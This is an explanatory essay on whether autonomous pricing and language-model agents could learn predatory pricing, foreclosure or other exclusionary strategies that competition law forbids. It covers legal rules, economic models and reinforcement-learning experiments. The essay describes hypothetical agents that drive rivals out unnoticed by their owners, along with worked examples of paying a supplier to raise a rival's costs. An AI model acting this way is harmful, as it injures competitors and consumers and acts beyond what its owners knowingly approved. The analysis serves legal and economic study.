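# Could autonomous economic agents learn exclusionary strategies that competition law would prohibit?

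## What exclusion means in competition law, and what an autonomous economic agent is

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, forbids powerful firms from gaining or keeping their position by shutting rivals out of a market instead of outselling them. Firms now leave many of the decisions it covers to autonomous economic agents, which are software that sets prices, buys, sells or negotiates towards a goal without a person approving each decision. Researchers have mostly studied whether such software could learn to collude with competitors to keep prices high. A less familiar question is whether it could learn an exclusionary strategy, meaning conduct that gains or keeps market power (the ability to keep prices above the competitive level) by weakening rivals through means other than a better or cheaper offer.

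Suppose that two online shops sell most of the printer ink in a country. The larger one lets software set its prices, with the sole goal of earning as much as possible over the next three years. The software also receives data about the smaller shop, such as its published accounts and how often it runs out of stock. Most weeks the larger shop charges €14 for a cartridge that costs it €10. Whenever the smaller shop runs low on cash, the software cuts the price to €8. After the third cut, the smaller shop closes, and the software raises the price to €17 and keeps it there. Nobody at the larger shop asked for this pattern, and they may not have noticed it.

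### Why low prices and failed rivals are usually lawful

The weeks of low prices in that story are not suspicious by themselves. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law, says in its guidance that prices can be too low, but not very often. Its example is a petrol station owner who cannot match the discounts of the station down the street without going out of business. The FTC says this happens in many competitive markets, and the cheaper station may simply be more efficient. Even a firm that sells below its own costs breaks no law unless the low price is part of a strategy to eliminate competitors, and that strategy has a dangerous probability of creating a monopoly. In a trade with as many sellers as petrol, one company is unlikely to sustain the losses long enough to achieve this.

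A rival's failure is also weak evidence of unlawful exclusion. In *Brooke Group*, the leading American case on predatory pricing, the Supreme Court held in 1993 that a target's painful losses are "of no moment to the antitrust laws if competition is not injured" (quoted in the Monopolization and Dominance Handbook, *Specific Forms of Monopolizing Conduct*). The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, takes a similar position. Its *Guidelines on the application of Article 102 of the Treaty* (2026) accept that less efficient firms may shrink or leave the market as a result of competition on the merits, which the Commission defines as competition that gives consumers lower prices, better quality and a wider choice of products in both the short and long term.

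Courts also worry about mistaking hard discounting for predation. Applied Antitrust's *Antitrust Law* stresses that a judge who makes this mistake punishes the price cuts that the law exists to protect. The mistake is easy to make because exclusion and vigorous competition "can be difficult to discern" from one another, as the appeals court wrote in *United States v. Microsoft* (quoted in *Overview of the Monopolizing Conduct Requirement*).

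A useful test is whether the conduct would make sense if the rival were going to stay. The European Commission treats conduct as harmful by its very nature where, for instance, the firm has no economic interest in it other than restricting competition. Selling ink at a loss of €2 a cartridge appears to meet that description, since the loss pays off only if the smaller shop leaves the market. But the same prices could have an innocent explanation. If a shop short of cash sold off its stock cheaply, software that merely matches the lowest price in the market would cut its price at the same moments.

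### Four ways to exclude a rival

*Predatory pricing* means giving up profit through low prices to drive out or discipline a rival, in the expectation of higher profit later. For example, a bus company might run free buses a few minutes ahead of a newcomer's until the newcomer gives up, then bring back the old fare. The later gain that makes up for the lost profit is called recoupment. The legal concept is narrower than the economic one. The Supreme Court's definition, which Applied Antitrust reproduces from a 1986 case, requires a price below some appropriate measure of cost, but a firm can give up profit and still cover its costs.

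*Foreclosure* means denying or worsening a rival's access to supplies, customers or a platform it needs. The FTC gives the example of a town in the 1950s whose only newspaper refused advertisements from any business that also advertised on the local radio station. The newspaper monitored the station's broadcasts and ended its contracts with firms that advertised there. The Supreme Court found that this strengthened the newspaper's hold on local advertising and threatened to eliminate the station. Foreclosure can also restrict rivals' access to supplies. The FTC stopped a large drug maker from enforcing ten-year exclusive contracts for an essential ingredient. The contracts had kept other manufacturers out and let the company raise its price by more than 3,000 per cent.

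A firm can also leave its competitors in business but weaken them by *raising rivals' costs*, which means making their inputs or operations more expensive so that they compete less strongly. A big taxi company might pay drivers far more than it needs to, knowing that a small competitor must match the pay and can afford it less. Ignacio Herrera Anchustegui and Julian Nowag discuss such overpaying and overbuying in a 2017 article on ride-hailing firms, which the University of Oxford's *AI Database* summarises. Raising rivals' costs can overlap with foreclosure, since a supplier that charges a rival double both raises the rival's costs and worsens its access.

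*Sabotage* means directly damaging a rival's product, systems, reputation or operations. For example, a café owner might post invented stories of food poisoning at the café next door. Much sabotage is already illegal under other laws, but competition law can also apply when the saboteur is dominant. The European Commission lists actively dismantling infrastructure that a competitor relies on as an example of conduct that can be harmful by its very nature, citing the case against Lithuania's state railway. It also treats misleading information as a strong sign of unfair competition, citing its 2024 decision against the drug maker Teva for disparaging a competing product.

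An agent's options depend on what its owner has connected it to. Software that controls only a price list can engage in predatory pricing but can do little else to exclude rivals. Foreclosure requires some control over contracts, purchases or rankings, and sabotage requires a way to reach the rival or its customers.

### The American and European rules

In the United States, the main rule on exclusion is Section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which makes it a crime to monopolise, or attempt to monopolise, any part of trade between the states or with foreign nations. The maximum penalties are $100 million for a corporation and, for an individual, $1 million and ten years in prison (United States Code, *Monopolizing trade a felony; penalty*, 2011). Section 1 applies only to agreements. Section 2 also covers one firm acting alone, as the Congressional Research Service's *Antitrust Law* (2025)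 explains, and a finding of monopolisation requires two elements. The firm must have monopoly power, which courts typically infer from a market share of at least 60 per cent and substantial barriers to entry. It must also have engaged in exclusionary conduct, which means excluding rivals by something other than a superior product or business acumen. Merely having a monopoly is lawful, and so is charging high prices, as the FTC points out. Courts give much weight to whether the practice has a legitimate business justification.

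The European counterpart is Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits the abuse of a dominant position. The European Commission adopted its first full Guidelines on exclusionary abuses on 3 September 2026 and withdrew its 2009 guidance, according to its page *Application of Article 102 TFEU*. A firm is dominant if it can behave to an appreciable extent independently of its competitors, its customers and ultimately consumers. Under the Guidelines, a market share of 50 per cent or more, held over a sustained period, is evidence of dominance in all but exceptional circumstances, and dominance is generally unlikely below 40 per cent. To be abusive, a dominant firm's conduct must depart from competition on the merits and be capable of having exclusionary effects, though the firm may try to justify it. A rival need not go bankrupt, because exclusionary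 effects also include higher barriers to entry, limits on a rival's growth, and a reduction in its ability or incentive to compete. A dominant firm also bears a special responsibility, so it may have to refrain from practices that are open to its smaller competitors.

An ink seller with 5% of the market could therefore copy the pricing pattern above and probably not break either rule. The two systems also differ on details such as whether the seller must be likely to recoup its losses. Both apply to the firm, not its software, which leaves open how far the software's choices count as the firm's own.

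### Two kinds of agent

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error in which actions that bring more reward become more likely. For a pricing agent the reward is profit. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, used a simple version called Q-learning, which is transparent enough to follow by hand. The program keeps a table with a row for each situation it can recognise and a column for each price it can charge. Every cell holds an estimate, Q(s, a), of the present and future profit from charging price *a* in situation *s*. After each round the program updates the one cell it has just used:

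new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

π is the profit just earned, s′ is the situation that follows, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate in that situation's row. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far new experience overrides old. The discount factor δ, below 1, sets how much later profit counts. In most rounds the program charges the price with the highest estimate, but it occasionally tries one at random because otherwise it might never find a better one.

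The ink shop's program could use this table. The first time it charges €8 while its rival is short of cash, π is negative, which lowers the estimate for €8 in that situation. The estimate can recover only if charging €8 sometimes leads to the rival's closure, a situation with a high value of its own, and δ is close enough to 1 for that value to outweigh the loss. The table also needs a row for "rival short of cash", because an agent that observes only past prices cannot time its cuts in this way unless the rival's prices happen to reveal the state of its finances.

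This kind of learning is slow. The programs that Calvano and colleagues built typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, and a shop that changed its prices every hour would take more than eleven years to complete 100,000. A firm would have to do most of the training in a simulated market or use a faster method. According to the University of Oxford database, J. Manuel Sánchez-Cartas and Evangelos Katsamakas found in 2024 that the same technique, simple Q-learning, could also choose where to position a product before pricing it.

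A language-model agent is a large language model with tools, memory and a goal, so that it can act over many steps. Its developer trained it on a large body of text, and usually with reinforcement learning on various tasks as well, but the firm that deploys it need not train it on profit. The firm can instruct it to run a shop and make as much money as possible, connect it to the price list, the ordering system and an email account, and leave it running. Such an agent can do far more than choose from a row of prices. It could email a supplier to ask for an exclusive contract, which a Q-learning program cannot do unless its designer included that option in the table. Before acting, many of these models also produce a reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working out what to do, whereas a Q-table holds only numbers.

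### Three senses of "learn"

The claim that an agent "learned" to exclude a rival can mean three different things, and evidence for one provides little information about the others.

The agent may have found the strategy by trial and error. It cut prices at various times, and because the cuts made when a rival was weak earned more in the end, it now makes those cuts more often. It needs no concept of a competitor or of driving one out, only a reward that rises when the competitor has gone.

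A language-model agent may instead work out the strategy by reasoning, without earlier episodes to learn from. For example, it might read in the news that a competitor has unpaid bills, conclude that two months of low prices would drive the competitor out of business, and lower its prices. It could do this in its first week of business, against a rival it has never met.

Or the model may copy the strategy from human business writing in its training data. Accounts of price wars are common in business histories, case studies and court judgments, and a model can imitate the sellers they describe without checking whether the strategy would be profitable in its own market. Training on these texts might also make the model less likely to use predatory pricing, since many of them explain that it is illegal.

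It is hard to tell whether a model is reasoning or copying, because it can do some of both in a single paragraph. One test is to change the market so that the familiar tactic of cutting prices to drive out a competitor loses money, for example by letting a new competitor enter at no cost the day after the old one fails. An agent that works out the consequences should then leave its prices alone, while one that copies the tactic would probably cut them anyway.

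### How exclusion differs from collusion

Exclusion weakens or removes rivals, whereas collusion depends on their staying in the market and cooperating. The 2020 experiments by Calvano and colleagues became a reference point for work on collusion because they documented both the high prices and the strategies behind them. Their Q-learning sellers, usually two of them, settled on prices somewhat below the monopoly level but well above the competitive equilibrium (an equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no participant can gain by changing only its own). When one seller undercut the other, a period of low prices followed as punishment, and then both gradually returned to the old level. The programs did not communicate, and nobody had instructed them to collude. Such collusion is hard to prosecute because enforcers typically need an explicit agreement, which Section 2 and Article 102 do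 not require. A punishing price cut can look much like a predatory one while it lasts, and low prices that discipline a rival without removing it fall somewhere between punishment and predation. But these experiments could not have shown a rival's exit, because each program faced the same opponents throughout a session.

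## When driving out a rival pays, and what pricing software changes

A profit-maximising agent has a reason to drive out a rival only if it would earn more by doing so than by sharing the market. Many economists doubt that predatory pricing often meets this condition. In *The Economics of Predation*, Besanko, Doraszelski and Kryukov (2014) repeat a 1994 remark that places the practice somewhere between rare and mythical.

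### Why economists doubted that predation pays

The doubts go back to *Predatory Price Cutting* (McGee, 1958), an article about Standard Oil, John D. Rockefeller's refining company. The company was reputed to have ruined small competitors by cutting prices in one market after another. McGee searched the record of the court case that ended with its break-up in 1911 and found little evidence of this. Aaron Director of the University of Chicago Law School had predicted that result from logic alone.

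A firm that wants to push the market price below cost must be ready to serve everyone who comes to it at that price, so a dominant firm can lose more than its rivals. Standard Oil often had 75 per cent of the market or more. At 75 per cent, it would sell three times as much as all its competitors together and, with the same unit costs, lose about three times as much. Profits from other markets do not make a price war any cheaper, because the firm could have put that money to better use.

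The competitors can also shut down for a while, leave the large firm to serve all the customers at a loss, and reopen when it raises the price. Even bankruptcy may not help the predator, since someone else can buy a bankrupt competitor's refinery and start it up again. And if newcomers can enter the market quickly, they will do so as soon as the price rises, so the predator may not recoup its losses even after driving out every rival.

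McGee thought a would-be monopolist would do better to buy its competitors than to fight a price war. It could offer them more than their businesses were worth under competition and start charging monopoly prices at once. According to the government's own brief, Standard Oil acquired 123 refineries. This part of McGee's argument is weaker today than the rest, because he assumed that no law prevented the purchases, and merger control now often stops a dominant firm from buying its main competitors.

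Giocoli (2022), in *The Chicago School and the Irrelevance of Predation*, describes predatory pricing as the first target Chicago scholars chose in challenging the American law of exclusion. Their challenge largely succeeded. Dalton and Esposito (2007), in *Predatory Price Cutting and Standard Oil*, call the influence of McGee's article "astonishing" and see it as a foundation of the Supreme Court's position. Since 1993, a plaintiff in the United States has had to show both that the price was below cost and that the defendant had a reasonable prospect of recouping its losses.

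McGee's reasoning is sound if the rival can pay its bills while it waits, everyone knows everyone else's costs and intentions, and each market is independent of the others. Later economists asked what happens when these assumptions fail.

### Rivals who run out of money

In theory, a small shop in a price war could borrow until the war ends. The lender would know that the shop will be profitable again and would keep lending, so the larger firm would have no reason to start the war. In practice, a lender can see that the shop is losing money but cannot easily tell whether the cause is a temporary attack or bad management, so it may refuse more credit to any shop with poor results. That rule is sensible for the lender, but it lets the larger firm win by keeping the shop's results poor for long enough. Patrick Bolton and David Scharfstein built a well-known model of predation based on such financial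 constraints in 1990.

This reply works only where the two firms have unequal access to money. A start-up with rich backers may have more of it than the established firm, in which case the start-up can be the predator. Wansley and Weinstein (2023) argue that venture capitalists have an unusual reason to fund predation, because they can profit even if the start-up never recoups its losses. Later investors only have to believe that it will, so that the venture capitalists can sell their shares at a good price before anyone finds out.

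### Reputation across many markets

The game theorist Reinhard Selten showed that it is harder than it looks to explain why a money-losing price war in one town would deter competitors in the next. Suppose a chain store faces one possible entrant in each of a series of towns, one after another. If the entrant stays out, it gets 0 and the chain gets a monopoly profit of more than 1. If the entrant comes in and the chain shares the market, the entrant gets *b*, a number between 0 and 1, and the chain gets 0. If the entrant comes in and the chain fights, the chain gets −1 and the entrant gets *b* − 1, which is a loss.

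In the last town, the chain has no later entrants to deter, so it shares the market. The entrant in the second-last town can therefore work out that the chain has no reason to fight there either, because a fight would not change what happens in the last town. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so the chain never fights.

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, changed one detail. The entrants now believe there is a small probability *p* that this particular chain actually gains from fighting. An ordinary chain then has a reason to imitate one that does, because a single failure to fight would give it away and every later entrant would come in. With *n* towns still to go, counting its own, an entrant stays out if

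p > bⁿ

Suppose *b* is one half and *p* is one tenth. With three towns left, bⁿ is one eighth, which is more than *p*, so the entrant comes in. With four left, bⁿ is one sixteenth, so the entrant stays away. A 10 per cent doubt would therefore let a chain with 100 towns keep the first 97 to itself, and even a 1 per cent doubt would let it keep the first 94.

Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached a similar result while building McGee's main point into their model. In any single market, the established firm always earns more by sharing than by fighting. It fights anyway, even if the rival stays and the firm can never recover the loss in that market. As the entrants' doubts become very small, price wars become very rare, but the threat still deters some entry. Fear of price wars could therefore keep competitors out of a market that has none. Milgrom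 and Roberts suggest that a similar fear may explain why Procter & Gamble did not bring its Folger's coffee to New York City, after its entry elsewhere in the eastern United States, where Maxwell House was the established brand, led to price wars.

The theory applies only if entrants hear about earlier fights and expect the same treatment. The outcome is also less clear when the entrant has a reputation to protect. In Kreps and Wilson's second model, each side is unsure about the other, and both may keep losing money in the hope that the other gives in first.

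### Low prices as a signal of low costs

A low price can also deter a competitor by suggesting that the seller's costs are low. Suppose an established seller has a unit cost of either €10 or €6, and only the seller knows which. A newcomer with a unit cost of €9 could survive against a €10 seller but not a €6 one. If the established seller sets a price so low that a €10 seller would not find it worthwhile to match, the newcomer can conclude that the seller's cost is €6 and stay away.

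Milgrom and Roberts (1982) showed in *Limit Pricing and Entry under Incomplete Information* that using a low price to deter entry depends on the seller having private information about its costs. A rational entrant that already knows those costs has no reason to look at today's price, since it can calculate what competition will be like after it enters. When the price accurately signals low costs, the entrant stays out because entry would have been unprofitable. Such prices may stay above cost and be hard to tell from an efficient firm's ordinary prices.

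### Learning by doing

In some industries a firm's costs fall as it gains experience, so besides bringing in revenue, each sale lowers the seller's future costs and denies a competitor the same experience. Luís Cabral and Michael Riordan showed mathematically in 1994 that this can lead to something resembling predation. Besanko and colleagues then used a computer to find out how common it is.

Their model has two firms and one new buyer in each period. A beginner's unit cost is 10, and it falls by 25 per cent each time the firm's experience doubles, until it levels off at about 3.3. A firm can leave the market and collect a scrap value, and a new firm can pay to enter. Each firm sets its price so that

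marginal revenue − cost + B + Y × D = 0

B is what the firm gains by becoming more experienced. D is what it gains by stopping the rival from doing so, and Y is the probability that the rival would make the sale if the firm did not. The price falls when B or D rises. Part of each gain comes from the rival's possible exit. That part is larger the more a sale raises the chance that the rival leaves, and the more the firm's future is worth without the rival.

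For exactly the same costs and customers, Besanko and colleagues found three equilibria. The table compares the two extremes.

| | Aggressive equilibrium | Accommodative equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms' opening price | −34.78 | 5.05 |
| Leader's price after the first sale | 0.08 | 5.34 |
| Chance that the other firm then leaves, per period | 22% | 0% |
| Average price in the long run | 8.26 | 5.24 |
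| Total benefit to consumers, discounted | 104.18 | 109.07 |

In the aggressive equilibrium, the firms at first pay buyers to take the product. Whichever firm wins the first sale charges almost nothing until its rival leaves, most likely by the fourth period, and then raises its price to about 8.60. In the accommodative equilibrium, both firms survive. Which equilibrium occurs depends on the firms' expectations, because firms that expect predation to work choose the extreme prices that make it work. Consumers lose less from the aggressive equilibrium than its long-run price suggests, because they benefit from low prices during the early price war.

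Besanko and colleagues found such behaviour across a wide range of settings, including some with almost no learning, so it is hard to argue from theory alone that predation is rare. But their model has only two firms. With three or more, each would prefer another to pay for the price war, since every survivor benefits when a competitor leaves. The model also assumes the firms have already worked out their best responses to each other. If two learning programs trained in such a market, they might not reach an equilibrium, and if they did, which one might depend on where they started.

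### Raising rivals' costs, which can pay at once

All the strategies above give something up now for a reward that may never come. Raising rivals' costs, which Steven Salop and David Scheffman analysed in the 1980s, can be profitable without that sacrifice. Competitors whose costs go up charge more or sell less, and the firm that raised their costs can then raise its own price. The strategy is profitable when the price the firm can charge rises by more than its own cost per unit.

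The larger ink shop from the previous section might sell 1,000 cartridges a month at €14, while the smaller shop sells 100. The larger shop could pay a supplier €300 a month to charge the smaller shop €2 more per cartridge. The smaller shop would have to raise its price, and the larger one could then charge €15 without losing customers. It would gain €1,000 and pay €300, so it would be €700 better off in the first month. The smaller shop would pay at most €200 a month to avoid the surcharge, so it could not outbid the larger one for the supplier's help.

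This strategy can work without anyone leaving the market. The smaller shop can't wait for it to end, because the larger shop can afford to continue indefinitely. But if the smaller shop can buy the same ink from another supplier for €10, the €300 is wasted.

Some versions do require spending first. *Algorithmic Predation and Exclusion* (Cheng and Nowag, 2023) discusses Hell, a programme at the ride-hailing company Uber that identified drivers who also worked for a competitor and offered them extra rides and bonuses. Uber had to reward only those drivers, while a competitor without the same data would have had to increase its costs by paying all its drivers more, buying their exclusivity or recruiting new ones.

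### What software is supposed to change

Two works from 2023 argue that algorithms weaken the sceptical case. Leslie's *Predatory Pricing Algorithms* (2023) argues that software can find the rival's customers and offer the low price only to them, which answers the objection that the larger firm loses more. Software can also commit to a price war in ways that people cannot, whereas sceptics say that nobody believes a threat to go on selling below cost. Leslie also describes new ways for the predator to recover its losses, including locking customers in and manipulating prices, in response to the objection that the rival will return before the predator has recovered its money.

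To analyze targeted pricing, Cheng and Nowag divide customers into marginal ones, who might switch to a competitor, and inframarginal ones, who will stay. A firm that can tell them apart cuts prices only for the first group. After the rival has gone, it can raise prices only for those least likely to leave, which gives newcomers less opportunity to enter the market. Cheng and Nowag conclude that courts should reconsider how they treat recoupment.

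Cheng and Nowag argue that loyal customers will accept a higher price once the alternative has disappeared, especially where a product becomes more useful as more people use it. This is their reply to the objection that if these customers would pay more, the firm should already have been charging it.

Firms cut prices selectively long before computers existed. Standard Oil allegedly cut prices only where it had competition, and manufacturers have long offered different prices to different wholesalers. Software lets sellers do this cheaply for individual customers, including ordinary shoppers.

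### A worked example

We can use the ink shops to see how much difference targeting makes. The larger shop's unit cost is €10 and its price is €14. It has 1,000 customers of its own, who each buy one cartridge a month. Another 100 customers are contested and currently buy from the smaller shop. While the two shops share the market peacefully, the larger one earns 1,000 × €4 = €4,000 a month. Cheng and Nowag recommend this kind of baseline in principle, because the cost of predation is what the firm would have earned by accepting its competitor.

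Now the larger shop charges €8 for six months, and the smaller one closes. The larger shop takes over the 100 customers and raises its price to €15, so it earns 1,100 × €5 = €5,500 a month. That is €1,500 more than before, and we assume this gain lasts forever.

If the shop has to cut every price, it sells 1,100 cartridges at a loss of €2 each. Its monthly profit of €4,000 becomes a loss of €2,200, so it gives up €6,200. If it can cut the price for the contested customers alone, it still earns €4,000 from the others and loses only €200 on the contested ones. The smaller shop faces the same pressure from a price of €8 either way.

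Let L be the profit forgone each month during the price war, G the monthly gain afterwards, and δ the monthly discount factor, so that €1 next month is worth €δ now. Predation pays if

L × (1 + δ + δ² + … + δ⁵) < G × (δ⁶ + δ⁷ + δ⁸ + …)

Adding up the two series gives

L × (1 − δ⁶) / (1 − δ) < G × δ⁶ / (1 − δ)

and cancelling 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ⁶ > L / (L + G)

If the firm cuts all its prices, the right-hand side is 6,200 / 7,700, or 0.805. Its sixth root is about 0.965, so predation pays if δ is above that. If the firm cuts only the contested prices, the right-hand side is 200 / 1,700, or 0.118, and the threshold falls to about 0.70.

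An ordinary firm is more patient than either figure requires. If it discounts the future at 10 per cent a year, its monthly factor is about 0.992, and even cutting every price would pay. This is because the example assumes that the rival is certain to leave and that nobody ever takes its place, which McGee said a predator could not count on. If the gain lasted for only two years, cutting every price would cost €37,200 and bring in €36,000, so it would lose money however patient the firm was. Targeted cuts would cost only €1,200, which the firm would recover within a month of the rival's exit. For a patient firm, then, targeting matters mainly because predation can pay without a long and secure monopoly.

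### Would the advantage last?

The answer depends on whether the firm can keep its low price from its own customers. A contested customer could buy ten ink cartridges at €8 and sell nine to neighbours, which would be much harder to do with taxi rides. Customers can also get the low price without resale, for example by opening a new account or pretending they are about to leave. If a quarter of the larger shop's own customers got the low price, the shop would forgo another €1,500 a month, and the threshold would rise from 0.70 to 0.90.

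Targeting also requires good data. Cheng and Nowag concede that fully personalised prices were more theoretical than practical when they wrote, and that it is much easier to identify drivers who also work for a competitor than shoppers who are about to switch. Since then, a Consumer Reports investigation has found the grocery service Instacart charging shoppers different prices for the same items, the Boston Globe reports. This makes it more plausible that a retailer could vary its prices by customer, though it would also have to identify which customers are a competitor's.

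The smaller shop may have software too. If it matches the €8 price, it hurts itself and may save the larger shop money, because some of the contested customers will stay where they are. It would do better to compete for the loyal customers who provide the larger shop's profit. Cheng and Nowag point out that a newcomer with enough data could make targeted offers to a dominant firm's loyal customers. If such offers forced the larger shop to cut its regular price by €1, it would forgo another €1,000 a month and the threshold would rise to about 0.87. A rival without the data could respond only by lowering prices more widely, and it may not notice the larger shop's targeted offers until its customers have gone.

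Targeting does not prevent a competitor from closing for six months and coming back, which was McGee's point. An online shop with no stock and few staff could do this at little cost, but one with a warehouse lease and a bank loan probably could not. The table shows how the monthly discount factor above which predation is profitable changes with the example's assumptions.

| Change to the example | Every price cut | Only contested prices cut |
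|---|---|---|
| None | 0.965 | 0.70 |
| The rival leaves in only half of cases | 0.981 | 0.77 |
| The gain lasts for two years | never pays | 0.70 |
| A quarter of own customers get the low price | 0.965 | 0.90 |
| The rival forces a €1 cut for own customers | 0.965 | 0.87 |
| All four together | never pays | 0.986 |

In the last row, the three-quarters of the predator's own customers who do not get the low price pay €13. Targeted predation is then less attractive than crude predation was under the original assumptions, although a very patient firm would still do it. Leslie, and Cheng and Nowag, therefore seem right that targeting can make predation much cheaper, but the saving depends on the product and on what the competitor knows.

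The claim about commitment is less convincing. A program that always undercuts newcomers resembles the chain store in Kreps and Wilson's model that gains from fighting, and competitors who knew about it might stay away. But they also know that the owner can switch the program off once losses mount. And unless the owner could announce the program's rule credibly, they would have to work it out from its prices.

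However, committing to respond to a rival's prices may soften competition instead of driving the rival out. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) found that some online retailers can change their prices more often than others and respond automatically to competitors. In the paper's model, these simple algorithms can raise prices. MacKay and Weinstein explain why in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*. A slower seller knows that the faster one will undercut whatever it charges, so it sees little point in charging less. It keeps its price up and accepts losing some customers, while the faster seller stays a little below it. Both earn more than under ordinary competition, and neither leaves the market. An agent in such a market might find threatening a competitor more profitable than removing it. The model does not cover a rival that is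 about to run out of money, for which the result could be different.

Of the new ways to recoup losses, earning the money back during the price war is the easiest to assess. *Rummaging through the Bottom of Pandora's Box* offers this as an alternative to the usual two-stage account, for a retailer that sells many products and uses one group of them as loss leaders. If shoppers who come for cheap ink also buy expensive paper, the shop may recoup its losses before the competitor closes. But then the low price might be profitable even if the competitor stayed, which weakens the case for calling it predation. Lock-in would help more clearly after the competitor left, because its old customers could not easily switch back if it returned.

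### What an agent trained on short-run profit would do

An agent that learns only from the current month's profit has, in effect, a discount factor of zero. Selling below cost to remove a rival is never worthwhile for it, with or without targeting, because the reward comes in later months. It might still drive a competitor out. If it could win the contested customers at €11, it would, because that immediately earns €100 a month. The smaller shop might then close, but this would normally be ordinary competition.

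Agents with longer horizons are harder to judge from their settings alone, because a learning program usually applies its discount factor once per round, however long the round is. If the program changes its prices monthly, a factor of 0.95 lies between the two original thresholds, so targeted predation would pay and general price cuts would not. If it changes them daily, the same factor makes €1 a month from now worth about 21 cents, and neither strategy would pay. The daily factor would have to exceed about 0.988 for targeted predation to pay and about 0.9988 for general price cuts.

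A cut-off date has a similar effect. If training ends after six months, it includes the cost of the price war but none of the benefit. Without discounting, targeted cuts recover their cost in the seventh month and general cuts only in the thirty-first. A language-model agent told to earn as much as possible over three years, like the software in the ink shop story, would have time to recover the cost of either.

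Even a patient agent has to discover the strategy. A single month at €8 brings only a loss, and the agent has to keep its prices low for six months before it benefits. Predation is therefore harder to learn by trial and error than its profitability alone would lead us to expect, although researchers have trained programs that learned it.

Raising rivals' costs has no such delay. The agreement with the ink supplier earned €700 in its first month, so even an agent that ignores future profits could learn to repeat it, if it can make contracts as well as set prices. A short horizon therefore protects competitors from below-cost pricing but not from strategies that pay immediately, and even this protection requires that the agent be rewarded for profit. An agent rewarded for market share or sales growth would gain from selling below cost straight away, whether or not it ever recovered the losses.

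## Experiments in which reinforcement learning found predatory pricing

The clearest test of whether a learning agent would drive out a rival is a simulated market in which a firm must leave if it loses too many customers. Researchers used reinforcement learning to train three firms in such a market. When one firm had much lower costs than the others, it learned to start with a very low price, push out a rival and then raise its price.

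### Three firms and four periods

The market builds on a model that Reinhard Selten published in 1965. Each of the three firms sets a price in each of four periods. A firm has a constant unit cost c and its own level of demand D, which starts at 1. If it charges a price p, it sells

q = D − p

and earns

profit = (p − c) × (D − p)

Customers switch firms gradually. A firm that charges more than its rivals keeps most of its customers, but in the next period its D is lower and the cheaper firms' D is higher. A low price therefore brings in customers later. Once a firm's D falls below its cost, nobody would pay a price that covers the cost, and the firm leaves the market permanently.

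To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that a firm's D changes each period by the gap between the average market price and its own price. Firm 0 has a cost of 0.51, and its two rivals have a cost of 0.8. Firms that cared only about the current period would charge a price halfway between their cost and D, which at the start is 0.755 for firm 0 and 0.9 for its rivals. If firm 0 stays at 0.755, its rivals' D is still about 0.88 in the last period, so they survive. If it charges 0.55, their D drops to 0.88 after one period and 0.79 after two, and both are forced out of the market. The lower price reduces firm 0's first-period profit from 0.060 to 0.018.

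### Measuring the predatory incentive

The researchers needed a way to tell predation from ordinary competition. They started from a definition that the economists Janusz Ordover and Robert Willig proposed in 1981, which measures the predator's sacrifice against a less aggressive option. The less aggressive option here is the equilibrium of the same market if no firm could ever leave, which economists can work out with algebra. For each firm, the predatory incentive (PI) is

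PI = − Σ max(0, benchmark profit − actual profit), over the periods before the first exit of an opponent
  + Σ max(0, actual profit − benchmark profit), over the periods from that exit onwards

The first sum, the sacrifice, counts only periods before the exit in which the firm earned less than the benchmark, so a good period does not cancel out a bad one. The second sum, the recoupment, counts only periods after the exit in which the firm earned more than the benchmark. If no opponent leaves, PI is zero. A positive PI means the firm gained more after the exit than it gave up before it.

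The larger ink shop earned €4,000 a month while it shared the market. With the smaller shop closing after six months, the formula gives targeted price cuts a one-year PI of −€1,200 + €9,000 = €7,800. Cutting every price gives −€37,200 + €9,000 = −€28,200, so cutting every price did not pay within the year.

A positive PI does not prove that a firm did anything predatory. A firm that gave up nothing but earned more after a competitor failed would have a positive PI, as would a bystander that benefited from someone else's price war. An auditor would need to look at the two sums separately.

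### How the firms trained

Each firm had its own neural network, which turned what the firm could observe into a range of likely prices. After each batch of games, the learning algorithm made prices that had led to higher total profits more likely. The experiments used REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm of this kind, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which also limits how far one update can change the network. All three firms learned at the same time by playing against each other, which is called self-play.

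Two of the firms always had a cost of 0.8, while the researchers varied firm 0's cost from 0.42 to 0.95 in 60 equal steps. They also compared a setting in which firms could fully observe their rivals' demand with one in which they could not. They used five random starting points for each combination and did 1,200 training runs in total. Each run covered 20 million four-period games and took between six and ten minutes on one graphics card.

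The researchers tested whether the networks had found good strategies, since networks can stop changing without doing so. For each firm in turn, they held the other two fixed and searched a fine grid of prices for a better strategy. The largest improvement in any run was 0.032. As long as firm 0 had a clear cost advantage, it could not have raised its profit by more than about 5 per cent. The high-cost firms could sometimes have almost doubled their profit, but only because they were earning next to nothing. The outcomes were therefore close to equilibrium. Besanko and colleagues' model assumed that firms had already worked out their best responses, which left doubt about whether firms could learn them. This experiment helps to settle that doubt, because independent learners in this small market found them by trial and error.

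### Four outcomes, depending on cost

The result depended mainly on how firm 0's cost compared with its rivals' cost of 0.8.

| Regime | Firm 0's cost position | Who leaves | Predatory incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Very large advantage | Both rivals | Strongly positive for firm 0 |
| Predation | Large advantage | One rival | Positive for firm 0, and for the rivals too |
| Competition | Smaller advantage | Nobody | Zero |
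| Marginalisation | Severe disadvantage | Firm 0 | Positive for the two rivals |

The researchers show the price path for a cost of 0.51, which falls in the predation regime. Firm 0 starts by pricing close to its own cost. One rival exits by the third period, and the two remaining firms then raise their prices. In the benchmark without exit, firm 0 raises its price gradually from the start while the other two lower theirs slightly. The surviving rival has the same cost as the one that exits, and it profits from the exit.

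Hiding the rivals' demand made no significant difference. In that setting, a firm's strategy after training is a list of four prices. The ink shop's software timed its price cuts by watching its rival's finances. These firms didn't need that information because they had played the same market against the same kinds of rival millions of times, and the right moment to raise the price was always about the same.

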